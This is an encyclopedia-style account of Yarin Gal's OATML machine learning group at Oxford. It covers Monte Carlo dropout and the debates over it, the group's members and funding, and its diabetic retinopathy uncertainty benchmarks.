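# Yarin Gal's OATML research group at Oxford: its founding, growth, funding and change of research focus

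## Gal's Cambridge doctorate and the idea of measuring a neural network's uncertainty

The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) is a research group in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Oxford. Yarin Gal, a professor of machine learning, leads it. The group went public in October 2018, and its early work grew out of a question Gal had taken up as a doctoral student at Cambridge: how can anyone tell whether a neural network has grounds for its answer or is guessing? (A neural network is a program that learns to map inputs to outputs by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until it fits a set of examples.)

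### Gal's path to 2017

According to a copy of Gal's CV from about 2018, he finished a double degree in mathematics and computer science at the Open University of Israel in 2009, aged 18, and worked as a software engineer at a biometrics company until 2011. He took an MSc in computer science at Oxford in 2011–12 under Phil Blunsom, a specialist in natural language processing. His master's thesis, on machine translation, already used a Bayesian approach. Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over unknown quantities and revise it as data arrive, so they give a range of plausible values, each with a weight, rather than a single best guess.

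From 2012 to 2016 Gal did his PhD at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani, professor of information engineering and head of the university's Machine Learning Group. According to the speaker's biography for his keynote talk *History of Bayesian neural networks* (Ghahramani, 2016), Ghahramani had earned a doctorate from MIT, held a postdoctoral post in Toronto, and helped found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. He worked on probabilistic machine learning, particularly on ways of approximating Bayesian calculations that are too large to do exactly. Much of what Gal published in his first years at Cambridge was about Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution over whole functions and so give every prediction an error bar. Neural networks, which were then overtaking all other methods on images and speech, did not provide such error bars.

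Google paid for three years of Gal's doctorate through its European Doctoral Fellowship in Machine Learning, and the chipmaker Qualcomm paid for the fourth through an Innovation Fellowship. In 2016–17 Gal held two research fellowships at once, one in computer science at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, and one at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Oxford then appointed him in 2017.

### An answer with no basis

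In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal describes a hypothetical website that uses a neural network to identify a dog's breed from a photograph. The network was trained on pictures of dogs and distinguishes the breeds well. If someone uploads a picture of a cat, the network has no way to decline, so it returns a dog breed, possibly with a high score. Gal wanted the network to still return its best guess, but with a signal that the picture was unlike anything it had been trained on.

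Classifiers give each class a score between 0 and 1, and Gal's complaint was that people read these scores as confidence. The scores look like probabilities because they come from the softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive values that add up to one. Far from the training data, the function learned in training extrapolates, and its raw output can grow very large, which the softmax converts into a score close to 1. Many other functions would have fitted the same examples about as well but given different outputs there, and a single trained network doesn't show how much those outputs vary.

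The disagreement is what Gal called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as readings from an imprecise sensor or experts' conflicting labels for a blurred scan. More examples of the same quality will not reduce this noise. A better sensor might, as Gal pointed out, but that means changing the measurement. High model uncertainty is a reason to collect more examples or to pass the case to a person, while heavy noise is a reason to accept a wide margin of error.

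Gal already connected this to AI safety, though in a narrower sense than the group later adopted. He set aside the concern, common in the field at the time, about agents that exploit flaws in their own reward, and looked at ordinary trained models whose mistakes could endanger life. One example was the first death involving an assisted driving system, in which a low-level component failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. He argued that a component able to signal high uncertainty could have alerted the driver to take over. That is plausible, but it depends on the uncertainty estimate actually being high in such cases, and much of the later argument about his method is about whether it would be.

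### Monte Carlo dropout

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over values for each weight, instead of a single value. Gal traced the idea to work at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, and David MacKay and Radford Neal developed it in the 1990s. It never caught on among people who built large networks, because the approximations either performed badly or required too much computing power. A common version doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. Gal wanted a method that would work on the networks people already had.

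He found it in dropout, a technique engineers were already using to stop networks from memorising their training examples. Each time the network processes an example during training, dropout sets a random selection of its units to zero. Each unit is switched off with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. This prevents memorisation because no unit can depend on any other being active. At test time, engineers usually turn dropout off and rescale the weights to compensate for the extra active units, so the network gives the same answer every time it receives the same input.

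In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on.

1. A Bayesian prediction averages over all possible settings of the weights, each counted according to how probable the training data make it. The distribution that supplies those probabilities is the posterior, and for a network of any size nobody can compute it.
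2. Variational inference, a standard way round this, picks a simpler family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. Gal and Ghahramani chose an odd-looking family. Each weight matrix is a fixed matrix whose columns a set of coin flips either keeps or sets to zero. Drawing from this distribution is the same act as applying dropout.
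4. They then wrote out the quantity that variational inference has to minimise. One part measures how badly the network fits the data, which they estimated with a single random draw per example. The other keeps the distribution near its starting point and reduces to a penalty on large weights. With suitable constants, the sum is the loss that engineers were already minimising when they trained with dropout and the usual weight penalty.

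So anyone who had trained a network this way had, without intending it, fitted an approximate posterior. Each pass with dropout switched on is a draw from it. To get at the uncertainty, run the same input through the network T times with fresh coin flips, and call the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a network that predicts a single number:

predictive mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

predictive variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − (predictive mean)²

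The last two terms of the variance together give the spread of the T outputs, which is the model uncertainty. The term 1/τ represents noise in the data. It does not depend on the passes but follows from the training settings through τ = (1 − p)l²/(2Nλ), where p is the dropout rate, N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight penalty, and l is a length-scale that expresses how smooth one expects the function to be.

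This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, needs no new architecture or retraining. It requires T passes instead of one, but these can run in parallel, and Gal and Ghahramani found that ten were enough for a reasonable estimate.

To see what the spread adds, suppose two networks each make five passes over a photo, and each pass gives a probability that the photo shows a dog.

| | Five passes | Mean | Standard deviation |
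|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.32 |
| Network B | 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.5 | about 0.01 |

The averages are the same, so they can't distinguish the two cases. Only Network A's estimate is uncertain. Its output varies from pass to pass, which suggests that it has not learned enough about pictures of this kind. Network B consistently classes the photograph as ambiguous, as it might a blurred shot of a small furry animal, and more training data would probably not change that.

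To detect this difference in classifiers, Gal's thesis uses the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes, where entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. Network A scores about 0.32 bits and Network B less than 0.001. Semantic entropy, the measure the group developed years later for language models, also involves running a model several times and studying how its answers vary.

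In the 2016 paper, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image network, on a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then showed it twelve images of the same digit 1, each rotated further than the last, with 100 passes per image. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the scores varied across the passes over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so one would want the system to refer such images to a person. A softmax score alone could have made the 5 look like a safe reading.

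The paper also tested dropout, a technique engineers already used, quantitatively against two purpose-built Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. On Boston Housing, a set of 506 data points, dropout's average error was 2.97, against 3.01 for probabilistic backpropagation and 4.32 for an older variational method. The standard errors on the two lower figures are close to 0.2, so the gap between them is too small to be meaningful. Dropout's consistency across the datasets is stronger evidence in its favour. It had the lowest or joint lowest error on nine of the ten, and the best log-likelihood on all ten. Log-likelihood is a score that penalises a method for error bars of the wrong size as well as for wrong predictions.

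Gal himself acknowledged weaknesses in the method. Its uncertainty estimates have no fixed scale. A standard deviation of 5 may be high on one dataset and normal on another, so a user has to compare it with the values on held-out examples. Variational inference also tends to understate uncertainty, because its objective penalizes a distribution far more for covering settings the posterior rules out than for missing settings the posterior allows. Gal thought this did little harm in practice. He also conceded that coin flips were a crude approximation of the real posterior.

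### Whether the spread shrinks as data grow

In 2016 Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher at DeepMind, raised a more basic objection in a note subtitled "Bayes, Bootstrap and the Dangers of Dropout". If the spread of predictions across the passes measures what the model has not learned, it should fall as the model learns more, but with dropout it does not necessarily do so.

Suppose a model has one weight, which training has settled at 2, and a dropout rate of 0.1. On each pass, the weight is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. For an input of 1, the standard deviation of the output is 2 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. This calculation doesn't include the number of training examples, so the spread is the same after ten examples as after ten million, whereas a proper posterior would have narrowed long before then. On this view, dropout measures something closer to a fixed amount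 of risk, which the engineer sets by choosing the dropout rate.

The objection matters most in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and uses its uncertainty to decide when to try something new. An experiment in the 2016 paper seems to show this problem. Gal and Ghahramani had a simulated agent choose each move using a single dropout pass. The dropout agent reached a given level of reward within 25 batches of training, while a standard exploration method took 175, but it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. They attributed this to the agent still sampling random moves when it should have been exploiting what it had learned.

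Gal's thesis partly answers this by pointing out that fixed randomness in one layer does not fix the randomness of the output, because later layers can amplify or reduce it. The one-weight model therefore overstates the problem for a deep network. But this does not guarantee that training will reduce the spread by the amount the data warrant.

Gal, Hron and Kendall replied more fully in *Concrete Dropout* (2017), where they thanked Osband for discussions that led to the work. They accepted the core of the complaint. When the dropout rate is fixed, a network can become more certain only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without losing its fit to the data, a problem they called a "degeneracy". Earlier work had dealt with this by trying many rates and keeping the best, which is slow for a large network and impossible for an agent whose data grow with every trial.

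Their fix was to let the network learn the rate along with its weights. The variational objective already contains a term that depends on the rate p, which people drop from the calculation when p is fixed:

−(K/N) × H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here K is the number of inputs to the layer and N is the number of training examples. H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so minimising the objective pulls the rate towards one half. Because N is in the denominator, this pull weakens as examples accumulate, and fitting the data then drives the rate towards zero. A wide layer, with a larger K, needs more data before that happens. A unit that is either on or off gives no gradient for adjusting p, so Gal and colleagues replaced the switch with a smooth approximation, the Concrete distribution, whose values lie between 0 and 1 but cluster near the two ends.

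They first tested it on datasets of 10 to 10,000 points along a straight line, with added noise whose standard deviation was set to 1. As the data grew, model uncertainty fell and the noise estimate approached the true value. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 in every layer and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. On handwritten digits, the method matched hand-tuned dropout at 98.6% accuracy. In a task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, it matched the reward of the earlier fixed-rate version, but unlike in that version, the agent's uncertainty fell from one trial to the next.

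Learning the dropout rate fixes the specific fault raised in the objection, because it ties the spread to the amount of data. In the experiments, the rate fell as the data grew but did not reach zero. A network that had seen 10,000 points on a straight line had very little left to learn about that line, yet it was still dropping at least a fifth of its units in each layer. The claim that the rate reaches zero in the limit rests on the formula. Learning the rate also leaves the approximating family as crude as before, so the spread can shrink and still be the wrong size. Nor does it help the many users who kept a fixed rate because that required no change to their code, which had been the method's original attraction. In 2018 Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still judged many of the most popular ways of estimating uncertainty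 poorly suited to problems where one decision leads to the next.

### A yearly meeting for the field

By then the subject was known as Bayesian deep learning. Its methods measure a neural network's uncertainty by treating its weights as uncertain quantities. In December 2016, months after submitting his thesis, Gal was lead organiser of the first in a regular series of workshops on the subject. It was held at NIPS, the large machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The announcement, NeurIPS's *Bayesian Deep Learning*, described a revival in which new methods were bringing back ideas from the 1990s, whose tools had fallen out of use because they could not cope with large datasets. Ghahramani gave the keynote on that history.

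According to Gal's CV, more than 2,000 people attended the workshop in both 2016 and 2017, and it was the second largest at the conference each year. These are an organiser's own figures, but the 2017 sponsors (Google, Uber, Qualcomm and Microsoft Ventures) also suggest interest well beyond a few university groups. Two of the meetings had taken place before OATML went public, and Gal came to Oxford as an organiser of the field's meetings and the author of one of its best-known methods.

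The workshop also became a place for researchers to criticise their own field. In *Bayesian Deep Learning*, their notice for the December 2021 meeting, Gal, Li and colleagues wrote of an "evaluation crisis", with most papers still testing their uncertainty estimates only on MNIST and CIFAR, two collections of small images. MNIST contains the handwritten digits that Gal and Ghahramani had rotated in 2015.

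## How the group formed in Oxford's computer science department and who joined it

OATML has no single founding date. Oxford appointed Gal associate professor of machine learning in 2017, and his CV of about 2018 lists three doctoral students he began supervising that year: Milad Alizadeh, Sebastian Farquhar and Lewis Smith. The CV dates his role as group lead from 2018. On 30 October 2018 he wrote on his personal University of Oxford page, *About Me*, "We've started a general ML [machine learning] research group in Oxford CS [computer science]". The group's website was probably already up by then, since the two oldest items in OATML's *News* are dated 17 October.

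The group's work was well under way before the announcement named it OATML in October 2018. Its first members had started in 2017, and in July 2018 Gal had posted twelve new papers on the same page, crediting collaborators and students for much of the work. The announcement used the word "general" and, like the group's name, did not commit OATML to Bayesian methods, the approach Gal was known for.

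### The post behind the group

A research group of this kind forms without a charter. An academic takes up a post, wins grants and recruits students and researchers, and colleagues come to call them that academic's group. Posts like Gal's more or less require this. In September 2026 the department advertised two similar jobs, one of them at Christ Church, in the University of Oxford's *Two Associate Professorships or Professorships of Computer Science (with Tutorial Fellowships)* (2026). The people appointed must do original research, secure funding for it and supervise students, and their jobs become permanent only after a review within the first five years. Gal's terms in 2017 may have differed in detail.

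These jobs also have two employers. Oxford's colleges are self-governing bodies that teach undergraduates in small groups, while the university's departments run laboratories, lectures and research degrees. Someone in a joint post teaches for both, draws a combined salary, and sits on the college's governing body as a trustee. Gal has been a tutorial fellow at Christ Church since 2017. The college calls its version of the post an "Official Studentship", although the holder is a member of staff. For the department, Gal taught Advanced Machine Learning in 2018–19 and, in 2023–24, a course with the same title as his thesis. OATML is part of the department rather than the college, and works from the department's Wolfson Building on Parks Road.

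Gal is both a professor and an associate professor at Oxford, because the first is a title and the second is a grade. He calls himself Professor of Machine Learning on his own page, while the department's profile, the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal*, has "Professor Yarin Gal" at the top and "Associate Professor of Machine Learning" underneath. Oxford gave him the title of full professor in 2025, according to the department's notice, the University of Oxford's *Three academics awarded title of Professor in 2025 Recognition of Distinction Exercise*, which also describes him as an associate professor. To qualify, according to Christ Church, an academic needs a continuing record of effective teaching and research of international standing. The award does not come with a new job. A Wikipedia article, *Titles of distinction awarded by the University of Oxford*, traces the practice to a decision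 of 1994–95 to confer such titles without changing anyone's salary or duties.

"Prof" in front of his name is no help in dating anything, since the group's news items already called him that in 2019.

### Among Oxford's machine learning groups

Oxford spreads machine learning over several departments. The University of Oxford's *AI, machine learning and data science* lists symbolic AI, multi-agent systems, deep learning and reinforcement learning under Computer Science, computer vision, robotics and medical applications under Engineering Science, and probabilistic and Bayesian modelling under Statistics. Gal brought with him Bayesian deep learning, which combines subjects listed under Computer Science and Statistics. Bayesian specialists, however, work in all three departments. *MPLS AI People*, a directory for the university's science division, lists Gal and Mark van der Wilk in Computer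 Science, Michael Osborne and Stephen Roberts in Engineering Science, and Yee Whye Teh in Statistics. Gal and van der Wilk had published together in 2014, when Gal was still at Cambridge.

The Oxford group closest to OATML in subject is probably the Machine Learning Research Group in Engineering Science, which combines sub-groups working on Bayesian theory, optimisation and many other topics, according to the University of Oxford's *Machine Learning Research Group*. Philip Torr's vision group, also in Engineering Science, is organised more like OATML, with one professor leading it. According to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning*, it dates from 2005, moved to Oxford in 2013 and has 25 to 30 people at any one time. OATML reached about that size within three years of its announcement.

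These groups overlap. One student profile in the Clarendon Scholars Association's *Cohort 2017* lists Osborne and Roberts in the engineering group and Gal at OATML as supervisors.

Centres for doctoral training (CDTs) connect the departments more systematically. A CDT is a four-year programme that admits students each year, with money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. According to Oxford's statistics department, DPhil is the university's name for a PhD, but staff tend to say "DPhil students" for people who apply to a particular supervisor and "CDT students" for the rest. Gal took both kinds. Of the nine doctoral students on his CV of about 2018, Smith, Andreas Kirsch and Tim Rudner came through the CDT in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS), and Farquhar through the one in cyber security.

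Engineering Science and Computer Science jointly hold the AIMS CDT, which was large compared with any single research group. It had 62 full-time students in 2017/18 and recruited 17 that year from more than 190 applicants, according to its *Annual Review 2017/18* (2018). This gave Gal, then a newly appointed associate professor, a supply of well-selected students whom he did not have to find alone. The review already lists two student papers written with him, one by Smith and one by Adam Cobb and Roberts.

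AIMS students spend their first year on taught training and choose a project and a department only at the end of it, according to *Autonomous Intelligent Machines & Systems* by UKRI, the UK's public research funder. This may be why Gal's CV gives Rudner's start year as 2018 and the group's website gives it as 2017. The later date could mark the start of supervision and the earlier one enrolment.

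Gal also belongs to the Oxford unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers organised into local units. The unit's entry for him, the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal*, lists him as head of OATML. The unit's members come from engineering, statistics and physics as well as computer science. ELLIS links researchers who already have their own groups, so membership did not change how Gal ran his.

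OATML is not part of the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which the University of Oxford and two London universities launched in 2026. The lab combines five existing groups, two of them from Oxford (FLAIR and WhiRL), to take on questions too big for a group under one professor.

In the text that its website supplies to search engines, OATML says it follows "pragmatic approaches to fundamental research in machine learning" and works with practitioners in medicine, autonomous driving, finance and astrophysics. Gal is more specific on his own page, where he describes the overarching theme of his research as understanding techniques that people developed empirically. Monte Carlo dropout is a good example, since it began with a technique engineers already used.

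### Counting the members

The table shows Gal's CV alongside two copies of OATML's member list, one from about the end of 2021 with 31 people and one from November 2026 with 30.

| Role | About 2018 | End of 2021 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Postdocs and senior research fellows | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Doctoral students | 9 | 22 | 13 |
| Master's students by research | not listed | 2 | 0 |
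| Associate members | not listed | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 11 | 31 | 30 |

The 2018 column is the least certain because it relies on a CV, which lists the people its owner supervises and may leave out other members of the group. Going by the start dates on the group's website, OATML had eleven doctoral students and two postdocs by the end of that year, including Panagiotis Tigas, Robin Ru and Challenger Mishra, who are not on the CV.

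At the end of 2021 the group consisted mostly of one professor, Gal, and 22 doctoral students. Its two early postdocs, Zac Kenton and Mishra, had left by 2020, according to OATML's *Group Members*. The only people ranked between Gal and the students were Freddie Kalaitzis, a senior research fellow, and Farquhar, who was still described as a graduate student in the group's news that October. Some supervision presumably came from outside the group or from older students helping newer ones.

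The students from the large early intakes then finished. An October 2025 copy of OATML's list of former members shows seven doctoral students leaving in 2023 and five more in 2024. The group did not replace all of them. The November 2026 list has 13 doctoral students, five of whom joined that year, so the number had recently been even lower.

Postdocs took some of the available places, with two in the October 2025 copy of the list and five in the November 2026 one. Gal seems to have wanted them to help supervise doctoral students day to day, lead projects and share the administration, the duties that the University of Oxford (2024) listed when it advertised for a postdoctoral researcher in the group in May 2024. This arrangement, unlike the one in 2021, put a layer of trained researchers between the professor and the students.

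The group has also gained associate members, whose ties to it vary widely. Tom Rainforth, an associate from 2019 to 2025, was a faculty member in Statistics with around ten doctoral students of his own. According to OATML's *Tom Rainforth*, his connection to the group was through joint projects and shared supervision. In November 2026 the eleven associates were four doctoral students, four senior research fellows, one faculty member and two programme staff. Two of the fellows, Tigas and Pascal Notin, had been doctoral students in the group and stayed affiliated afterwards.

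OATML's programme staff do no research. The group had employed a programme manager since 2022 when the University of Oxford advertised for one, with a closing date in February 2026. The job was to write grant proposals, report to donors, handle the group's finance and personnel matters, and oversee a support officer. The same advertisement described the group as having "20+ researchers and associates", a looser count than the website's, though the two may be consistent.

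The total fell only from 31 to 30, but without the associates the group shrank from 27 people to 19. Only Gal, Notin, Tigas, Freddie Bickford Smith and Gabriel Jones appear on both lists. All but Gal had changed roles. Jones, an associate on both lists, went from doctoral student to faculty.

These figures are uncertain. The group later reclassified three of the 22 doctoral students listed in 2021 (Ru, Bickford Smith and Jishnu Mukhoti) as associates, and without them the number of doctoral students fell from 19 to 13. Later lists also give dates of 2021 or earlier for four people missing from the 2021 copy, so the true total that year may have been as high as 35. The year beside a name does not reliably show when someone took up their current role. The 2021 list has Farquhar as "Postdoc, 2017", but he started his doctorate that year.

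Lists on different websites also differ. In September 2026 the department's profile of Gal named Shreshth Malik and Ruben Weitzman among his past students, but two months later the group's website still listed both as current. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* profile had named neither in January. The four past students the department added between January and September all joined in 2021, which makes it likelier that Malik and Weitzman had finished and that the group's list was out of date. If so, the group had 11 doctoral students of its own in November 2026 rather than 13. Errors of this size are too small to explain the drop since 2021, but a difference of one or two students between rosters means very little.

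### Where early members went

Aidan Gomez was a doctoral student from 2018 to 2023 and in 2019 co-founded Cohere, a company that builds language models. In July 2021 two other students, Jannik Kossen and Neil Band, gave a talk at Cohere on a paper they had written with Gomez, Gal and others.

Sören Mindermann joined in 2019 and left in 2023. He led a study with Jan Brauner, another of Gal's students, and Mrinank Sharma from Statistics. The study, which *Science* published in December 2020, examined how well government measures worked against Covid-19. Mindermann and Brauner later advised the UK Cabinet Office on mask-wearing. This work was very different from measuring the uncertainty of neural networks, and was an early sign of how much freedom Gal's students had in choosing problems.

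Farquhar stayed the longest of the 2017 students. Christ Church, Gal's college, elected him to a junior research fellowship in September 2021. He then became a postdoc in the group and, by October 2025, an associate senior research fellow, but the November 2026 list no longer includes him. Notin, who arrived in 2019, still held that rank in November 2026. As a student, he led OATML's side of a project with Debora Marks's laboratory at Harvard Medical School to predict which genetic variants cause disease. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2021.

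Clare Lyle and Rudner have returned as invited speakers. Lyle, a doctoral student from 2018 to 2023, was at Google DeepMind by February 2026, when she spoke in Oxford about reinforcement learning. Rudner joined New York University as an assistant professor and faculty fellow in autumn 2022, although OATML's list of former members shows him as a doctoral student until 2024. By October 2025 he was at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, and he spoke to the group online about using probabilistic methods to make language models more robust and transparent.

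## Who has paid for the group's people and research

OATML is part of a university department and publishes no accounts of its own. Public information about its funding comes from announcements, Gal's CV and the acknowledgements in papers. Many of these sources name a funder but not an amount. Oxford and Christ Church pay Gal's salary, and most of the early students brought their own scholarships. The rest has come from public money, company support and philanthropy.

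### Gal's two Turing fellowships

Gal has held two fellowships with almost the same name. One was a Turing Fellowship, which he received in 2017 from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research on data science and AI. Queen Mary University of London said in 2018 that there were more than 250 Turing Fellows, and described its own as senior academics who would spend part of their time at the Institute. Gal's CV lists the post as an appointment and mentions no grant with it. It also lists a Heller Research Fellowship in computer science for 2016–19, without giving a sum.

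The Turing AI Fellowship was far more selective. Gal was one of the first five holders, all appointed for five years, according to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*. His project ran from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024, according to the university's *Democratising Safe and Robust AI through Public Challenges in Bayesian Deep Learning*. In July 2026, nearly two years after the project's end date, his University of Oxford page on the group's website still listed him as a Turing AI Fellow.

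The notices from Oxford and the government don't give a figure for Gal's award. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* gives a budget of £46 million for the whole scheme. Of this, £37.5 million was for later calls. The first five fellows shared £8.5 million, according to the government's announcement of 24 October 2019, *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare*. An equal split would have given each of them £1.7 million, but the shares may well have differed because one of the five, Neil Lawrence, held a senior fellowship.

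The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021) doesn't show the size of Gal's award either, because its accounts put all sponsored fellowships on one line, with spending of £1.2 million that year. Individual sums are easier to find for some later fellows, such as Philip Torr, whose award was £3,063,356 according to the University of Oxford. But Torr held a different type of fellowship under the scheme, meant for building a centre of excellence, so Gal's award can't be estimated from his.

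### Scholarships that came with the students

Gal's CV from about 2018 lists a funder or a centre for doctoral training (CDT) for eight of his nine doctoral students. Several of them later won further awards.

| Student | Support listed about 2018 | Later award |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan Gomez | Clarendon scholarship | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, 2019 |
| Clare Lyle | Rhodes scholarship | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, 2020 |
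| Tim Rudner | Rhodes scholarship, AIMS CDT | Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship, 2021 |
| Angelos Filos | J.P. Morgan | J.P. Morgan PhD Fellowship, 2021 |
| Andreas Kirsch | Clarendon scholarship, AIMS CDT | |
| Joost van Amersfoort | DeepMind scholarship | |
| Lewis Smith | AIMS CDT | |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Cyber Security CDT | |
| Milad Alizadeh | none listed | |

The Clarendon Fund is an Oxford University scholarship scheme, and the Rhodes Trust pays for students from around the world to study there. Open Philanthropy was a US grant-maker with a large programme on the risks of advanced AI. OATML said Open Philanthropy's fellowship would support Lyle's research for five years. Rudner was one of four doctoral students to win the 2021 European award from Qualcomm, which had also helped fund Gal's doctorate.

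All of these awards went to individuals, so Gal could not have moved the money to another student or project. They still helped him build the group, because a student with a scholarship costs a supervisor relatively little. This probably helps explain how a new associate professor could take on nine students. Such students are also less tied to the aims of any one grant, which is consistent with the freedom they had in choosing problems.

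### Postdocs, projects and prizes

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, paid for Zac Kenton's postdoc position in 2018–19. The group therefore received philanthropic money connected with effective altruism from its first year, well before language models became its main subject.

The largest project grant with a published figure went to Freddie Kalaitzis, the group's senior research fellow. In May 2022 OATML announced that he would lead a €1 million European Space Agency project on super-resolution, which turns blurred satellite images into sharper ones. The project aimed to make the technology safer, more accountable and open to everyone. Two months later Kalaitzis, the agency's Phi-lab and the company WhyHow released WorldStrat, a large open collection of high-resolution satellite images with super-resolution as its example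 application.

It is harder to tell who paid for the more recent hires. The University of Oxford's *Research Associate in Foundational AI Safety* (2024) advertised a one-year postdoc contract at £36,024 to £44,263 and named no funder. The group's programme manager reports to "donors", but the job advertisement did not name them.

One public grant comes from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which awarded $371,000 (£274,000) to Gal and Lin Li, a research associate in the group, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*. The grant runs from March 2026 to July 2027 and pays for research staff, computing, evaluation, and conference travel or other dissemination. The project trains language models to resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

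That comes to about £193,000 a year. The group's five postdocs would cost between £180,000 and £221,000 a year in salaries at the 2024 rates, before pensions, overheads or computing, so other funders must be paying for some of the postdocs.

Gal is also an academic partner in the SOFAIR Lab, which four universities set up to develop open-source AI. The lab's studentships are based at University College London, with visits to Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. The lab therefore provides OATML with shared students at most, not a grant.

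Judging by the announcements, prizes have brought the group more recognition than research money. Gal was on the European Innovators Under 35 list in 2019 and was one of five Samsung AI Researchers of the Year in 2021. In 2022 he, Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann and Mrinank Sharma won a social impact award from Oxford's science division for their Covid-19 work.

### Paying for better tests

Intel's support began in September 2018, a month before Gal announced the group. The University of Oxford's *Real World Benchmarks for Deep Probabilistic AI* describes a project with Intel Labs, using Intel's servers, to build realistic tests of Bayesian deep learning, but gives no funding amount. The plan included a public competition at Gal's yearly workshop. Gal pursued the same idea on a larger scale under his Turing AI Fellowship, which began a year later.

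Both projects responded to a problem with how the field measured progress. Researchers usually compared their methods on UCI, a collection of small datasets, some with only a few hundred examples. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* that these comparisons favoured methods that would not work on large networks. Gal and Ghahramani had themselves relied on such datasets in 2016.

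Their alternative was a medical task based on diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors screen for it with photographs of the eye. Christian Leibig and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a network's uncertainty could help decide which photographs a doctor should check. Filos and colleagues turned this into a public benchmark with open code, so that researchers with no medical training could use it.

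The 2019 results reversed the ranking in the UCI comparison that Filos and colleagues cited, where mean-field variational inference had comfortably beaten Monte Carlo dropout. (The mean-field method learns a separate average and spread for each weight.) With no scans referred to a doctor, every method was right on about 84% or 85% of them, so any difference after referral came from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. When each model referred the half of the scans it was least certain about, accuracy on the rest was 91.3% for Monte Carlo dropout, 88.1% for the mean-field method and 86.1% for an ordinary network. Referring scans at random left accuracy at about 85%. Gal's own method, or an ensemble of networks using it, did best on the new test, which is a reason to want confirmation from other groups, though the code was open for anyone to check.

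### How the retinopathy benchmark works

Band, Rudner and colleagues built a larger version with researchers at Google, described in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022). It used a network about ten times as large and added harder tests.

1. Medical experts grade each photograph from 0, for no disease, to 4, for the most advanced stage. The benchmark counts grades 2 to 4 as sight-threatening, which is the point at which international guidelines recommend seeing an eye specialist.
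2. A network trains on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, a US collection, and learns to give the probability p that a scan shows sight-threatening disease.
3. For each new scan, a method such as Monte Carlo dropout makes five passes and averages them to get p. The uncertainty is the entropy of that average, so it is highest when p is 0.5.
4. The software ranks the scans by uncertainty and refers the top share, τ, to a doctor.
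5. It scores the model only on the scans that remain, and repeats this for every value of τ from 0 to 1.

If the uncertainty estimates are any good, the score should rise with τ. The measure combines model uncertainty with noise in the data, because either can cause a mistake. In the earlier dog photograph example, Networks A and B both averaged 0.5, so both would refer the picture.

On the 42,670 US test scans, Monte Carlo dropout was right 90.9% of the time with no referral and 97.4% after referring half. The model would make about 3,900 mistakes if it read every scan, and about 550 on the 21,335 it kept after referral. Referring half at random would leave more than 1,900 mistakes.

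Band and colleagues then tested the models on patients unlike those in the training data. In one test, networks trained only on scans up to grade 2 had to judge scans of grades 3 and 4, and they did reasonably well. After referring about half the scans, a network using Monte Carlo dropout judged all the rest correctly. An ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. Some other Bayesian methods did worse than the ordinary network.

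The other test used 2,929 scans from India, taken with different equipment. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) as a percentage. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased scan above a random healthy one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, none referred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
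| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble (three networks) | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

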